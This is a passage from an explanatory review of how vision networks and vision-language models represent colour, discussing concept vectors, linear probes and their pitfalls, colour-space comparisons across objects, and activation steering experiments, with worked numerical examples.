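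About 15% of first-layer units were also the best single unit for 20 or more concepts. Fong and Vedaldi also treated each concept's weights as a vector, and found that grass + blue − green came closest to sky. The similarity was only 0.17, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.81 for dog and cat, so this is at most weak evidence that concepts can be added and subtracted in this way.

Later work questions whether a concept has one set of weights. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses Network Dissection and Net2Vec as baselines, and describes Network Dissection as naive for assigning each concept to a single unit. It replaces the single global vector with many local ones, so that researchers can study how a concept varies. If tomatoes and cars are red in different ways, a global vector would average over the difference.

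### Concept activation vectors

A readout can detect red in a layer even if the rest of the network makes no use of it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, therefore tried to measure how much a concept affects the network's answers. They trained a linear readout to separate pictures of the concept from other pictures, often random ones, by their activations in one layer. The readout's weights, without the bias, form the concept activation vector, which points in the direction in which the readout's score rises fastest.

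The next step is to take pictures of one class, such as fire engines, and calculate how the network's score for that class would change if the activations moved a tiny distance along the vector. The result for the whole class is

TCAV score = (number of pictures whose class score would rise) / (number of pictures in the class).

Suppose that, in the four-unit layer, the score for "fire engine" is the sum of the warm-and-straight unit and the straight unit. Moving along (1, 1, 0, 0) raises the score, so red counts as important for fire engines. Moving along (1, 0, 0, 0), the vector from tomatoes and apples, leaves the score unchanged, so red appears to be irrelevant. The pictures used to define red can therefore determine whether it appears to matter for fire engines.

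Kim and colleagues found that red was important for fire engines in two widely used classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, which they present as confirming common sense. Their importance score counts only whether red's effect on each picture is positive or negative, so a score of 1 could mean that red has a tiny positive effect on every picture. They also found that readouts for colours were highly accurate in every layer, while readouts for objects and people became more accurate in later layers.

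Training on any two sets of pictures produces a vector, even if both sets are random. To rule out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times with different random pictures, and accepted a result only if the average TCAV score differed significantly from 0.5. This removes unstable vectors, but a stable vector can still represent the wrong concept.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) showed that a network's vector for red can also reflect features that occur with red. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained networks on three versions. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, the vectors for red and triangle had no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, the vectors were slightly similar, and when red and triangle always occurred together, they were nearly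 the same. In the version where only triangles were red, red got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the label depended only on stripes and shape.

Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading. They argue that the network probably didn't use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. But a network that treated red stripes as a sign of a striped triangle would also have made no mistakes if triangles were also the only red shapes in the test pictures. Testing the network on red striped squares would show whether it used red. Either way, the TCAV score alone can't separate the effect of red from the effect of triangles.

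Nicolson and colleagues also found that the vectors for different colours tended to point away from each other. Each shape had only one colour, so the vector for red also represented "not blue" and "not green". A red vector may also depend on position. If the example pictures have red only on the left, the vector represents red on the left. Results can also differ between layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, for 14% of concept-class combinations, at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result from the rest on whether the concept made the class more or less likely. They recommend computing vectors in several layers, checking how similar the vectors of related concepts are, and mapping which parts of the picture contribute. Researchers still use linear readouts heavily, now mostly on vision transformers, but in recent studies they pay more attention to what else could explain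 a high accuracy.

### Does a successful readout mean that the network has a variable for red?

An accurate readout doesn't show that the network has something like a variable for red, a single quantity that rises and falls with redness whatever the object. Olah gives the sixteen-unit code, with one unit for each coloured shape, as a counterexample. A readout can detect red from it perfectly, but only the readout groups the four red units together, and Olah doesn't think such a code should count as having a red feature.

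Training a readout on circles, squares and triangles and then testing it on stars can distinguish this code from one with a real red unit. The readout will detect a red star if the network has a red unit, but will miss it if the network has a separate unit for each red shape. Many studies test readouts only on new pictures of the kinds of object used in training, which can't distinguish the two codes.

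An even simpler problem is that colour can be read from networks that have learned nothing. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained readouts on the activations of AlexNet and ResNet-50 with random, untrained weights. The readouts identified colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50, where guessing would have been right one time in seven. Three random weighted sums of a pixel's red, green and blue values are normally enough to recover those values, because they give three equations with three unknowns. ReLU removes some of the information, but a layer has many more than three units.

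When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to name shapes or textures, colour could be read from them less accurately than before training, though still above chance. So a network can retain readable colour from its random initial weights even when its task gives it no use for colour. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the network learned to represent colour, and a comparison with an untrained copy is necessary.

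Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) prove in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that, with enough random units, a linear readout can recover almost any smoothly varying property of the input. The number of units that guarantees this grows in proportion to the number of properties, and doubles if the acceptable error is halved. A readout can therefore be accurate whether the property accounts for most of the variation in the activations or is a minor component of a large and mostly unrelated representation.

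The researchers predict the properties from the activations, and also predict the activations from the properties to measure how much of the variation in the activations the properties explain. A property can be easy to read out and still explain little of that variation. Suppose three units carry the three colour values and 297 other units vary just as much for unrelated reasons. A readout would recover the colour perfectly, but colour would explain only 3/300, or 1%, of the variation in the activations. The researchers also test whether the strongest directions of variation match the properties, and whether a readout trained in one visual style works in another.

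Their main experiment used cartoon scenes of four people and two animals, with 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, and the properties were the twelve coordinates that gave their positions. They compared DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, with an untrained copy:

| Test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Positions predicted from activations | 91% | 66% |
| Activations predicted from positions | 19% | 2% |
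| Second figure as a share of the highest possible value | 31% | 4% |

The first two rows show the percentage of variation explained. The untrained copy does fairly well on the usual test but very badly on the reverse one. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained a readout in one style and applied it to the other, the correlation between its predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one. They conclude that trained networks lie between the two extremes.

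The reverse test has its own weaknesses. A property can matter a lot to a network's answers while accounting for little of the variation. On very simple pictures, where position, size and colour explain most of the differences between pixels, an untrained network can also do well just by staying close to its input. On one standard set of plain coloured shapes, the reverse figure was 67% for the untrained DINOv3 and 11% for the trained one.

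The colour results come from a separate set of cartoon faces, in which skin and eye colour varied independently. The untrained DINOv3 predicted skin colour as well as the trained one, explaining more than 85% of the variation. For eye colour, the untrained network explained at most 23% and the trained network at least 67%. Size probably explains why the results for skin and eyes differ, since the skin covers a large area and the eyes only a few pixels. Being able to read out the colour of a large object on a plain background is therefore very weak evidence that a network has learned anything about colour.

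### Hue is a circle

Hue is also difficult for linear readouts because it is circular. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, red is 0, green is 1/3, blue is 2/3, and 1 is red again. Hues of 0.02 and 0.98 are nearly the same red, but a readout trained to output the hue has to produce numbers at opposite ends of the scale for them.

Suppose two activations give a hue's position on a circle, cos 2π*h* and sin 2π*h*. Any weighted sum of the two is a wave, which rises over half of the circle and falls over the other half, so it can't rise steadily from 0 to 1. If all hues are equally common, the best fit is

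predicted hue = 1/2 − (1/π) sin 2π*h*

which explains 6/π², or about 61%, of the variation. For red the formula gives 1/2, which is the hue of cyan, the colour directly opposite. The representation in this example is perfect, and the failure lies entirely in the choice of what to predict.

Kutluozen and colleagues found this kind of distortion in the cartoon faces, where the predicted hues bent away from the true ones at both ends of the scale. The readout for skin hue still reached a correlation of 0.93, which means it explained about 86% of the variation. If the faces covered all hues evenly, the activations must contain more than the two coordinates of a circle. But when the training pictures covered only part of the range of skin hues, the readout's predictions for the remaining hues were worse than always guessing the average, for both the trained and the untrained network. By contrast,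 a readout for face size explained 96% of the variation outside its training range in the trained network, and 20% in the untrained one.

One remedy is to train two readouts, one for the sine and one for the cosine, and compute the hue from both. Kutluozen and colleagues encode circular properties this way for their tests on other sets of pictures. Deciding whether something is red takes only one readout, because a straight line can separate the red part of the circle from the rest. But this can fail if pale colours lie closer to the centre of the circle. A readout along the red direction would then give 0.5 for a half-saturated red and 0.87 for a vivid orange 30 degrees away, so any threshold low enough to include the red would also include the orange.

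### Predicting colour from the object

A colour readout can also succeed without any colour in the picture. For *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) collected pictures of 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten typical colours, such as yellow for bananas. They converted the pictures to greyscale, evened out the brightness, and trained readouts on five vision transformers to predict the typical colour. The readouts were right for 40% to 44% of objects, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour. With the colours left in, they were right for roughly 76% to 82%.

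The readout's training pictures included none of the kinds of object used in the test, so it could not have memorised that bananas are yellow. It must have relied on something that a grey banana shares with other yellow things. Chen and colleagues trained a second readout to name the object. In the later layers of four of the five transformers, the colour readout's answer matched the typical colour of the named object in about 55% to 65% of cases, even when the name was wrong. This suggests that the colour readout often depends on what the object seems to be, though some of its success may come from simpler cues, such as a leafy texture that goes with green.

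A test using pictures of objects in unusual colours checked that greyscale conversion had left no trace of the original colours. After conversion, a readout could not recover an object's unusual colour but could still predict its typical one. The effect was also stronger in larger networks. In the DINOv2 family, accuracy on grey pictures rose from 42% in the smallest model to 48% in the largest.

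Ordinary photographs are poor material for testing how a classifier represents red. A readout trained on strawberries, tomatoes and fire engines may detect objects that are usually red rather than the colour itself, and so give a grey strawberry a high score. A fair test needs objects in colours they don't usually have.

Failed readouts are also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues examined two vision-language models, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, whose image networks started as copies of CLIP. After further training, object identity and typical colour were harder to read from these image networks than from the original CLIP. But much of the lost accuracy returned when the readout used activations from the language model that receives the image network's output, so the image networks had kept information that a linear readout couldn't easily use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*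 (2026) describes a similar case in language, where a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones. However, more flexible probes may learn the task themselves instead of revealing what the network already represents.

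## Is red represented the same way in every object?

A linear readout can detect red in both tomatoes and cars even if the network represents the two reds in different units. Its success therefore doesn't show whether repainting a car changes the network's activations in the same way as repainting a tomato. Taylor and Xu studied this question by comparing the colour spaces of different objects, without training a readout.

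### Comparing two colour spaces

Their measure first compares a layer's activations for an object in one colour with its activations for the same object in another colour, using Pearson's correlation. This is 1 if the two sets of activations rise and fall together exactly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. The correlations for all pairs of colours make up the object's colour space. The measure then correlates the colour spaces of two objects.

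Here is an invented example with three colours:

| Pair of colours | Mug | Chair | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Red and green | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Orange and green | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The chair's numbers are all 0.1 lower than the mug's, so the two colour spaces correlate at 1. In the hat, red is closer to green than to orange. Subtracting each column's average (0.467 for the mug and 0.5 for the hat), multiplying what is left row by row and adding up gives

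(0.433 × −0.2) + (−0.267 × 0.3) + (−0.167 × −0.1) = −0.15.

The square root of the sum of squares is 0.535 for the mug's remainders and 0.374 for the hat's. Dividing −0.15 by the product of these two numbers gives a correlation of about −0.75.

The second correlation compares how the colours are arranged but not how far apart they are, so it stays the same if all the similarities in one column shift by a constant or shrink in proportion. For example, an object with similarities of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.93 would also correlate at 1 with the mug, even though the network would barely distinguish the object's three colours.

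### Fifty objects in twelve colours

Taylor and Xu started with photographs of 540 objects and picked 50 whose greyscale versions produced very different activations in AlexNet's penultimate layer. This lowered the average correlation between objects from 0.25 to 0.13. They recoloured each object in twelve evenly spaced hues and gave all the pictures the same average luminance (roughly, brightness) and saturation. If luminance had varied, even a colour-blind network would have responded differently to the twelve versions, because some would have stood out more from the background. If saturation had varied, the paler objects would have had less variation in hue.

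Each object had a textured version, which kept its internal detail, and a silhouette version filled with a single colour. The networks were AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and CORNet-S, a small recurrent network whose stages are meant to correspond to areas of the primate visual system. Taylor and Xu sampled between six and nine layers in each network. Twelve colours form 66 pairs, so each object's colour space was a list of 66 numbers, one for each pair. The 50 objects gave 1,225 pairs of colour spaces to compare in every layer.

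In the first layer, the average correlation between colour spaces was above 0.98 in AlexNet and above 0.99 in the other four networks. From the middle layers onwards it fell in every network, for both textured objects and silhouettes. The fall started before the fully connected layers at the end, where each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, so those layers can't be the only cause. When the researchers shuffled the colour labels within each object, the average correlation was practically zero in every layer they checked.

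The same two researchers had found this pattern earlier in a larger set of pictures, in *Conjunctive Coding of Color and Shape in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Taylor and Xu, 2019). They ran all 540 objects through AlexNet in 36 colours each, and the objects' colour spaces became less alike from layer to layer.

The 2021 study fitted a straight line to each pair of objects, from the first layer to the penultimate one, and tested whether the average slope was below zero, which it was in every network. The test treats the 1,225 slopes as independent, but they come from only 50 objects, each of which appears in 49 pairs, so the results look more certain than they are. This hardly matters for the overall fall, which appears in all five networks, but it matters more for small differences between conditions.

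The fall was steeper for textured objects than for silhouettes in every network except GoogLeNet. Texture therefore seems to affect how these networks represent colour, but a difference in outline alone is enough to cause a fall.

Even the silhouettes differ in size as well as outline, since a top hat covers far more of the picture than a necklace, and they belong to different categories that the networks had learned to tell apart. Taylor and Xu therefore repeated the test with twelve plain bars of the same size, each at a different angle, in the same twelve colours. The colour spaces of the bars also diverged in later layers, so a change of angle alone can alter how these networks arrange colours.

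Another concern is that they had matched luminance and saturation using CIELUV, a colour space based on human judgements, and two colours that look equally bright to a person can have quite different pixel values. They got much the same result with a second set of pictures, in which luminance was the average of the red, green and blue values and saturation was the distance from grey.

### The effect of training

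The architecture accounts for a small part of the fall in similarity. In 100 copies of AlexNet and 100 of ResNet-50 with random weights, the colour spaces also became less alike with depth, but the change was much smaller than in the trained networks.

Taylor and Xu tested whether a network treats yellow differently in bananas because most of the bananas it was trained on were yellow. They used a ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet in which every picture had been redone in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that objects no longer had typical colours. The fall in this network was slightly steeper than in the ordinary ResNet-50 for textured objects, and about equal for silhouettes. This difference may not mean much, given the problem with the test, but the network clearly didn't need natural pairings of colour and object to develop different colour spaces for different objects.

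An object's colour space also changed through the network, so that its colour space in the penultimate layer correlated only modestly with the one in the first layer. The trained networks changed in similar ways, which suggests the change wasn't random. In every network except GoogLeNet, the penultimate layer arranged colours more like the other networks' penultimate layers than like its own first layer.

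Objects with similar shapes also don't reliably have similar colour spaces. In the 2019 study, Taylor and Xu tested whether pairs of objects whose greyscale versions were more alike also had more similar colour spaces, and found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 across AlexNet's layers. Pairs with similar colour spaces in the first layer were only slightly more likely than others to have similar ones in the penultimate layer (a correlation of 0.17).

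### Could a fading colour signal explain the fall?

If late layers barely represented colour, all twelve versions of an object would lie close together, and small irregularities could rearrange them. To rule this out, Taylor and Xu measured how strongly each layer distinguished an object's colours. They rescaled the activations for each colour to the same mean and variance, took the distance between each pair of colours, and divided it by twice the square root of the number of units. For two patterns with correlation *r*, this works out as

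strength = √((1 − *r*)/2)

which is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for exact opposites. In the invented mug, red and orange are 0.22 apart, and red and green 0.63.

By this measure, colour became stronger through most of AlexNet and dropped only in the final layer, but weakened overall in VGG-19. The other three networks showed no clear trend. The colour spaces still diverged in all five networks.

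The untrained networks are better evidence. They represented colour more weakly than the trained ones in every layer, but their colour spaces stayed more alike. The same was true of silhouettes compared with textured objects. If weak colour caused the divergence, both comparisons should have shown the opposite. This is convincing evidence that weak colour isn't the general cause, although fading colour may still have contributed in VGG-19.

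### Mixed units, unmixed populations

In 2017, Rafegas and Vanrell described colour and shape as strongly entangled in deeper layers. In 2018, they reported that colour-selective units in a network's first layer were also sensitive to orientation, and concluded that the two properties are entangled at every stage. This conclusion seems to conflict with a first-layer correlation above 0.98.

Taylor and Xu explain the difference by distinguishing single units from the whole population. Suppose a layer has four units, two that respond only to vertical bars and two that respond only to horizontal ones. In each pair, one unit gives 1 for red and −1 for green, and the other gives 1 for blue and −1 for yellow (before ReLU). All other activations are 0. Every unit's response depends on both colour and orientation, but the colour spaces for vertical and horizontal bars are identical. In both, red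 and green are 2 apart, blue and yellow are 2 apart, and red and blue are about 1.4 apart.

If we remove the blue–yellow unit for vertical bars and the red–green unit for horizontal bars, blue and yellow vertical bars produce the same activations, while red and green vertical bars are still 2 apart. The reverse is true for horizontal bars. The two remaining units respond exactly as before, so recording from either one alone would not reveal whether the whole layer represents colour the same way at both orientations.

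### Splitting a representation into parts

It helps to write the representation of object *o* in colour *c* as a sum of four terms:

*v*(*c*, *o*) = *m* + *a*(*o*) + *b*(*c*) + *i*(*c*, *o*)

Here *m* is the average over all the pictures. The object term *a*(*o*) is the average for one object in all its colours, minus *m*. The colour term *b*(*c*) is the average for one colour over all objects, minus *m*. The interaction term *i*(*c*, *o*) is what remains after subtracting the other three terms. If colour and object are fully independent, the interaction term is zero for every combination.

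In the four-unit layer for warm and curved shapes, with the tomato and the apple again counted as one shape, the red tomato splits up as follows:

| Term | Warm, curved | Warm, straight | Curved | Straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Object (fruit) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Colour (red) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

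For the red car, the mean and the colour term are the same, but the object and interaction terms have the opposite sign. The squared entries in each row sum to 1 for the object, 0.5 for the colour and 0.5 for the interaction. The object therefore accounts for 50% of the variation in this layer, and colour and interaction for 25% each.

Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, applied this split to real networks. They rendered 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds in 125 colours, analysed each category separately and averaged the results. The networks were AlexNet, the same architecture trained to recognise places, and an early VGG network. The table gives the percentage of variation in three late layers due to the colour term and the interaction term. The rest is due to the object term, meaning which particular chair or car was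 shown.

| Network | Term | Last pooling layer | First fully connected layer | Second fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Colour | 23.2 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| AlexNet | Interaction | 20.3 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| VGG | Colour | 15.0 | 22.6 | 25.0 |
| VGG | Interaction | 26.0 | 25.9 | 23.6 |
| Places network | Colour | 23.4 | 29.4 | 34.9 |
| Places network | Interaction | 27.7 | 29.3 | 24.8 |

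The interaction is about as large as the colour term, so the effect of colour is far from additive. But the interaction doesn't rise steadily through these layers, as the falling correlations between colour spaces might suggest it would. Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Aubry and Russell looked only at late layers, compared chairs with other chairs, and used colours that varied in brightness as well as hue.

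The interaction term also includes differences that a comparison of colour spaces leaves out. If turning one chair red moves its representation by 1, and turning another red moves its representation by 3 in the same direction, the average shift is 2 and each chair has an interaction of size 1, even though the two chairs' colours are still arranged in the same way.

AlexNet's second fully connected layer splits almost exactly like the four-unit layer: 52.5% object, 24.0% colour and 23.5% interaction. The resemblance is misleading, though, because the split depends on the number of objects. Suppose a colour change is equally long for all *n* objects, and *s* is the average cosine of the angle between the changes for two different objects (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). The colour term's share of the variation that colour produces, with the interaction making up the rest, is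 then

1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) *s*

With two objects whose changes are at right angles, this gives a share of one half. Aubry and Russell had between 191 and 1,261 models in each category, and with that many objects, a share of one half requires *s* to be about 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. On this rough estimate, red shifts the representations of different chairs in related but clearly different directions.

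Another test used coloured squares on coloured backgrounds. The interaction between the two colours accounted for 36% to 43% of the variation in the second fully connected layer, while the square's colour alone accounted for 13% to 20%. How these networks represent a red square therefore depends heavily on the colour around it.

### Equal colour spaces without a shared red

In the four-unit layer, going from green to red changes one unit for the fruit and a different one for the car. The changes are equal in size but at right angles, so the two objects share no direction for red. Their colour spaces are still identical for any number of colours, provided the two warm units respond to each colour in the same way. This is because swapping the first unit with the second and the third with the fourth turns every fruit pattern into the corresponding car pattern, and reordering units doesn't change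 any correlation or distance between patterns.

Something similar must happen in the first layers that Taylor and Xu measured. They counted every copy of a filter as a separate unit, which they explained in 2019 is closer to how neuroscientists analyse brain recordings. Painting an object changes the units that cover it, and the units covering a necklace are largely different from those covering a top hat. The correlation above 0.98 therefore means that the colours are arranged alike in both objects. It can't mean that red adds the same vector to both, so "independent" somewhat overstates the result.

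### Different colour spaces with a shared red

The opposite case is also possible. Suppose two units represent a cup and a car as follows:

| Colour | Cup | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Orange | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Green | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |

In the cup, red is 1 away from orange and about 3.2 away from green. In the car, these distances are swapped. Orange and green are 3 apart in both. The two colour spaces correlate at about −0.61, but in both objects the first unit is 1 for red and 0 for the other colours, so a single readout would detect red perfectly. Only the representations of orange and green depend on the object. We can't tell from a low correlation between whole colour spaces which colours are responsible for it.

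There is a further complication in using Pearson's correlation for the first step. Take a red object with the activations (30, 10, 20, 20) and another with (20, 20, 30, 10). In both, changing red to orange adds (1, −1, 0, 0) and changing red to green adds (0, 0, 1, −1). Colour simply adds on here, with no interaction at all. The correlations between colours are

| Pair of colours | First object | Second object |
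|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 1.0000 | 0.9950 |
| Red and green | 0.9950 | 1.0000 |
| Orange and green | 0.9950 | 0.9950 |

and the two colour spaces correlate at −0.5. The reason is that Pearson's correlation doesn't register a change that only makes an existing pattern stronger. In the first object, orange does just that, while in the second, green does.

Ordinary distances avoid the problem. Subtracting an object's pattern in one colour from its pattern in another cancels the object term, so if each colour adds the same pattern to every object, the distances between colours must be the same for every object. In the example, they are 1.4, 1.4 and 2 for both objects. Taylor and Xu repeated their analysis with distances in place of correlations, and the colour spaces still diverged in later layers. They present this as one check among several, but it is the one that shows the divergence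 isn't just a side effect of how they measured similarity.

### Newer networks

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the colour-space test on vision transformers, though some recent studies come close. *Beyond Color Geometry* followed eleven transformers layer by layer and found that in nine of them, the arrangement of colours became less human-like towards the output. The two exceptions were MAE models, which learn by filling in missing parts of pictures. However, the study compared the models with people and did not compare how they represent a colour in different objects.

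*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* modelled the final outputs of CLIP, DINO and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, as a sum of separate terms for properties such as shape, size, position and colour, with no interactions between them. The sum explained 40% to 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for an untrained network. These percentages exclude variation that readouts for the properties didn't use, so they can't be compared with Aubry and Russell's. They also cover all the properties together, and colour alone could be more or less additive than the others.

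When readouts were trained on only 10% of the possible combinations, networks that fitted the sum better also recognised new combinations better. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a much cleaner separation in three vision-language models, whose vectors for 36 coloured shapes split into independent colour and shape parts.

Sun (2026) came closest to a repeat in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, using two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. He took regions from ordinary photographs, rotated their hues by 90 degrees, and fitted a single linear map to turn the activations for any original region into those for its recoloured version. He then fed the mapped activations through the rest of the network and scored the result. A score of 1 means the result matched that for the recoloured picture, and 0 means the map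 did no better than leaving the activations alone.

| Network | Type | Early | Second | Third | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.602 | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.099 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 0.707 | 0.658 | 0.401 | 0.149 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 0.644 | 0.455 | 0.207 | – |
| DINOv2 | Transformer | 0.585 | 0.391 | 0.103 | – |

The table leaves out the transformers' last block because the activations that Sun changed there can't affect the output he measured.

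If colour added the same thing to every object, one map could work for all of them. The falling scores fit the idea that colour depends more on the object in deeper layers, and suggest that this is also true of transformers. But the map could also fail because a change of hue has different effects at different points of the colour circle, even in a single object. Sun has some evidence for this, because when he used a separate map for each 40-degree segment of the circle, the maps worked well even on shapes he had not used to fit them. A more direct test of dependence on shape was to fit a map on all shapes but one and try it on the one left out. This worked in all four cases in a middle layer but in only two of four in a deep one, which suggests that colour depends more on shape in the deep layer, though the sample is very small.

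Sun's measurements on rendered shapes indicate how a network could represent colour in a shared way across objects and still arrange the colours differently for each one. As an object's hue goes once round the colour circle, its representation traces a closed loop. Any such loop is a sum of simpler motions that go round once, twice, three times and so on in the same period. The first two accounted for 84% to 88% of the variation. They lay in nearly the same planes for every shape (the cosine of the angle between planes was at least 0.96), but their sizes depended on the shape.

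Even when two shapes use the same planes, a difference in radii can change which of two colours is closer to red. Suppose that for one shape the first motion has a radius of 2 and the second a radius of 1. Red is then about 3.5 away from the yellowish green a quarter of the way round the circle, and 4 away from cyan on the opposite side. If another shape has the radii reversed, the distances are about 4.2 and 2. Cyan is now closer to red than the yellowish green is, because the second motion is back where it started after half a turn. The real differences in radius may be too small to reverse the order, but any difference in the ratio of the two radii would make the colour spaces less alike.

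## Can one direction for red work across objects?

If a network uses the same code for colour across objects, a vector for red taken from one set of objects should also change the colour the network assigns to others. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Daniele Savietto and colleagues tested this on three open vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that one direction can represent red across many objects.

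### Averaging activations into a colour vector

In these models, an image network turns a picture into 256 vectors, one for each patch, and passes them to a language model, which processes them together with a written question. To find a vector for each colour, Savietto and colleagues made pictures of a single shape on a white background. Six colours, six shapes and 81 positions gave 2,916 pictures. They averaged the patch vectors for red shapes, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1:

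*v*(red) = (*μ*(red) − *μ*) / ‖*μ*(red) − *μ*‖

Here *μ*(red) is the average for red, *μ* is the overall average, and the double bars stand for length.

If every shape appears equally often in every colour, *μ*(red) − *μ* is the colour term *b*(red) from the split into object, colour and interaction terms. The interaction terms for red with each shape cancel out in the average, however large they are. The experiment therefore tests whether the part of red that all the shapes share is enough to change a model's answers, but doesn't measure how much of the representation depends on the shape.

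### Swapping red for blue

To make a model see blue instead of red, Savietto and colleagues replace every patch vector *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*(red)) *v*(red) + (*h* · *v*(red)) *v*(blue)

The dot product *h* · *v*(red) measures how far the patch vector extends in the red direction. The formula removes that amount of red and adds the same amount of blue. Suppose red is (1, 0, 0), blue is (0, 1, 0), and a patch of a rose petal has the vector (3, 1, 2). The dot product is 3, so the new vector is (0, 4, 2). The third number, which might represent texture, stays the same, and a patch with no red component doesn't change. Changing activations along a concept vector is called steering. Many steering methods add the same amount everywhere, but this one adds more blue where there was more red.

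When the red and blue vectors overlap, the swap leaves a component in the red direction. If blue were (0.6, 0.8, 0), the same patch would become (1.8, 3.4, 2), which has a red component of 1.8.

Savietto and colleagues tried the swaps on 60 photographs, ten for each of the six colours. They asked the model to name the object's colour in one word, and used only photographs for which its answer was correct before any change. They swapped each photograph's colour for each of the other five, which made 300 swaps. A swap succeeded if the model's answer was the new colour, and a more specific answer such as "lime" didn't count.

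They repeated the test with vectors from linear readouts and with readout vectors restricted to a few main directions. They also ran a harder test on pictures of several coloured shapes. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps.

| Test | Vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours in photographs | Ordinary readouts | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 |
| Colours in photographs | Restricted readouts | 32.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 |
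| Colours in photographs | Averages | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |
| Coloured shapes | Ordinary readouts | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Coloured shapes | Restricted readouts | 44.2 | 46.8 | 17.9 |
| Coloured shapes | Averages | 78.1 | 35.9 | 75.3 |

The averaged vectors did well in all three models on photographs with shadows, highlights and many shades, although each colour vector came from flat shapes with a single set of pixel values. In one demonstration, Qwen described a red rose as blue in otherwise normal prose. This is hard to explain unless the model uses at least part of the same code for red in roses and in the artificial shapes.

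### Why accurate readouts steer badly

The ordinary readouts detected colours in new artificial scenes with at least 99.6% accuracy, but their vectors almost never changed Qwen's or Gemma's answers. Savietto and colleagues think the readouts learned shortcuts, meaning directions that separate the training pictures but that the models don't use.

A readout's weights can fail in this way even when it detects redness exactly. Suppose the first unit's activation is redness plus brightness, and the second's is brightness alone. A readout with weights (1, −1) subtracts the brightness and recovers redness. But making an object redder changes only the first unit, so red's effect on the representation is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would also lower the second unit, and the rest of the network would respond as if the brightness had changed. Averaging gives the right direction, (1, 0), as long as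 the red pictures are no brighter or darker than the others.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the readouts, because they were trained on crowded scenes, while the averages came from pictures of single shapes. The type of readout also matters. The ordinary readouts use a single direction both to weight the patches and to detect the colour. In the test on coloured shapes, Savietto and colleagues also tried simpler readouts that weight all patches equally. In Qwen, these were worse for detection (88.3% against 99.9%) but much better for steering (53.5% against 0%).

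Shape was much harder to change than colour. On photographs of objects with a clear shape, averaged vectors succeeded in 19.7% of swaps in Qwen, 1.1% in InternVL and 25.8% in Gemma. Savietto and colleagues suggest that a plain drawn triangle has less in common with a triangular road sign than a patch of drawn red has with a red petal. So averaging doesn't work equally well for every concept.

### Vectors for coloured shapes

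For the test on coloured shapes, Savietto and colleagues made a separate vector for each of the 36 combinations, such as "red square" and "blue triangle". Each picture contained a shape A to be replaced, a shape C that should stay, and up to 40 other shapes. After replacing A's vector with that of a new combination B, they asked the model whether each of the three was present. A swap counted as successful only if the model answered yes for B and C and no for A. Success rates were above 75% in Qwen and Gemma, which is high for such a strict test. InternVL's rate was only 35.9%, but it was higher with restricted readouts.

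Savietto and colleagues take the success of averages as a sign that the models add colour and shape together. But researchers can average the activations for red squares whether or not that average is the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square. A more direct test would be to take the change in activations from red squares to blue squares and apply it to red triangles.

If each vector is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, the 36 vectors for six colours and six shapes vary in only ten dimensions, five for colour and five for shape. Restricting the readout vectors to their ten main directions raised the success rate from 0% to 44.2% in Qwen and from 2.0% to 46.8% in InternVL. This suggests that much of what the models use fits an additive pattern.

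Savietto and colleagues also compared the 36 vectors with one another and found that those sharing a colour or a shape were more similar than those sharing neither. In Gemma, the similarities for shared colour, shared shape and neither fell into ranges that didn't overlap, so similarity depended on whether two vectors shared a colour and hardly at all on which colour it was. The researchers conclude that colour and shape occupy independent dimensions.

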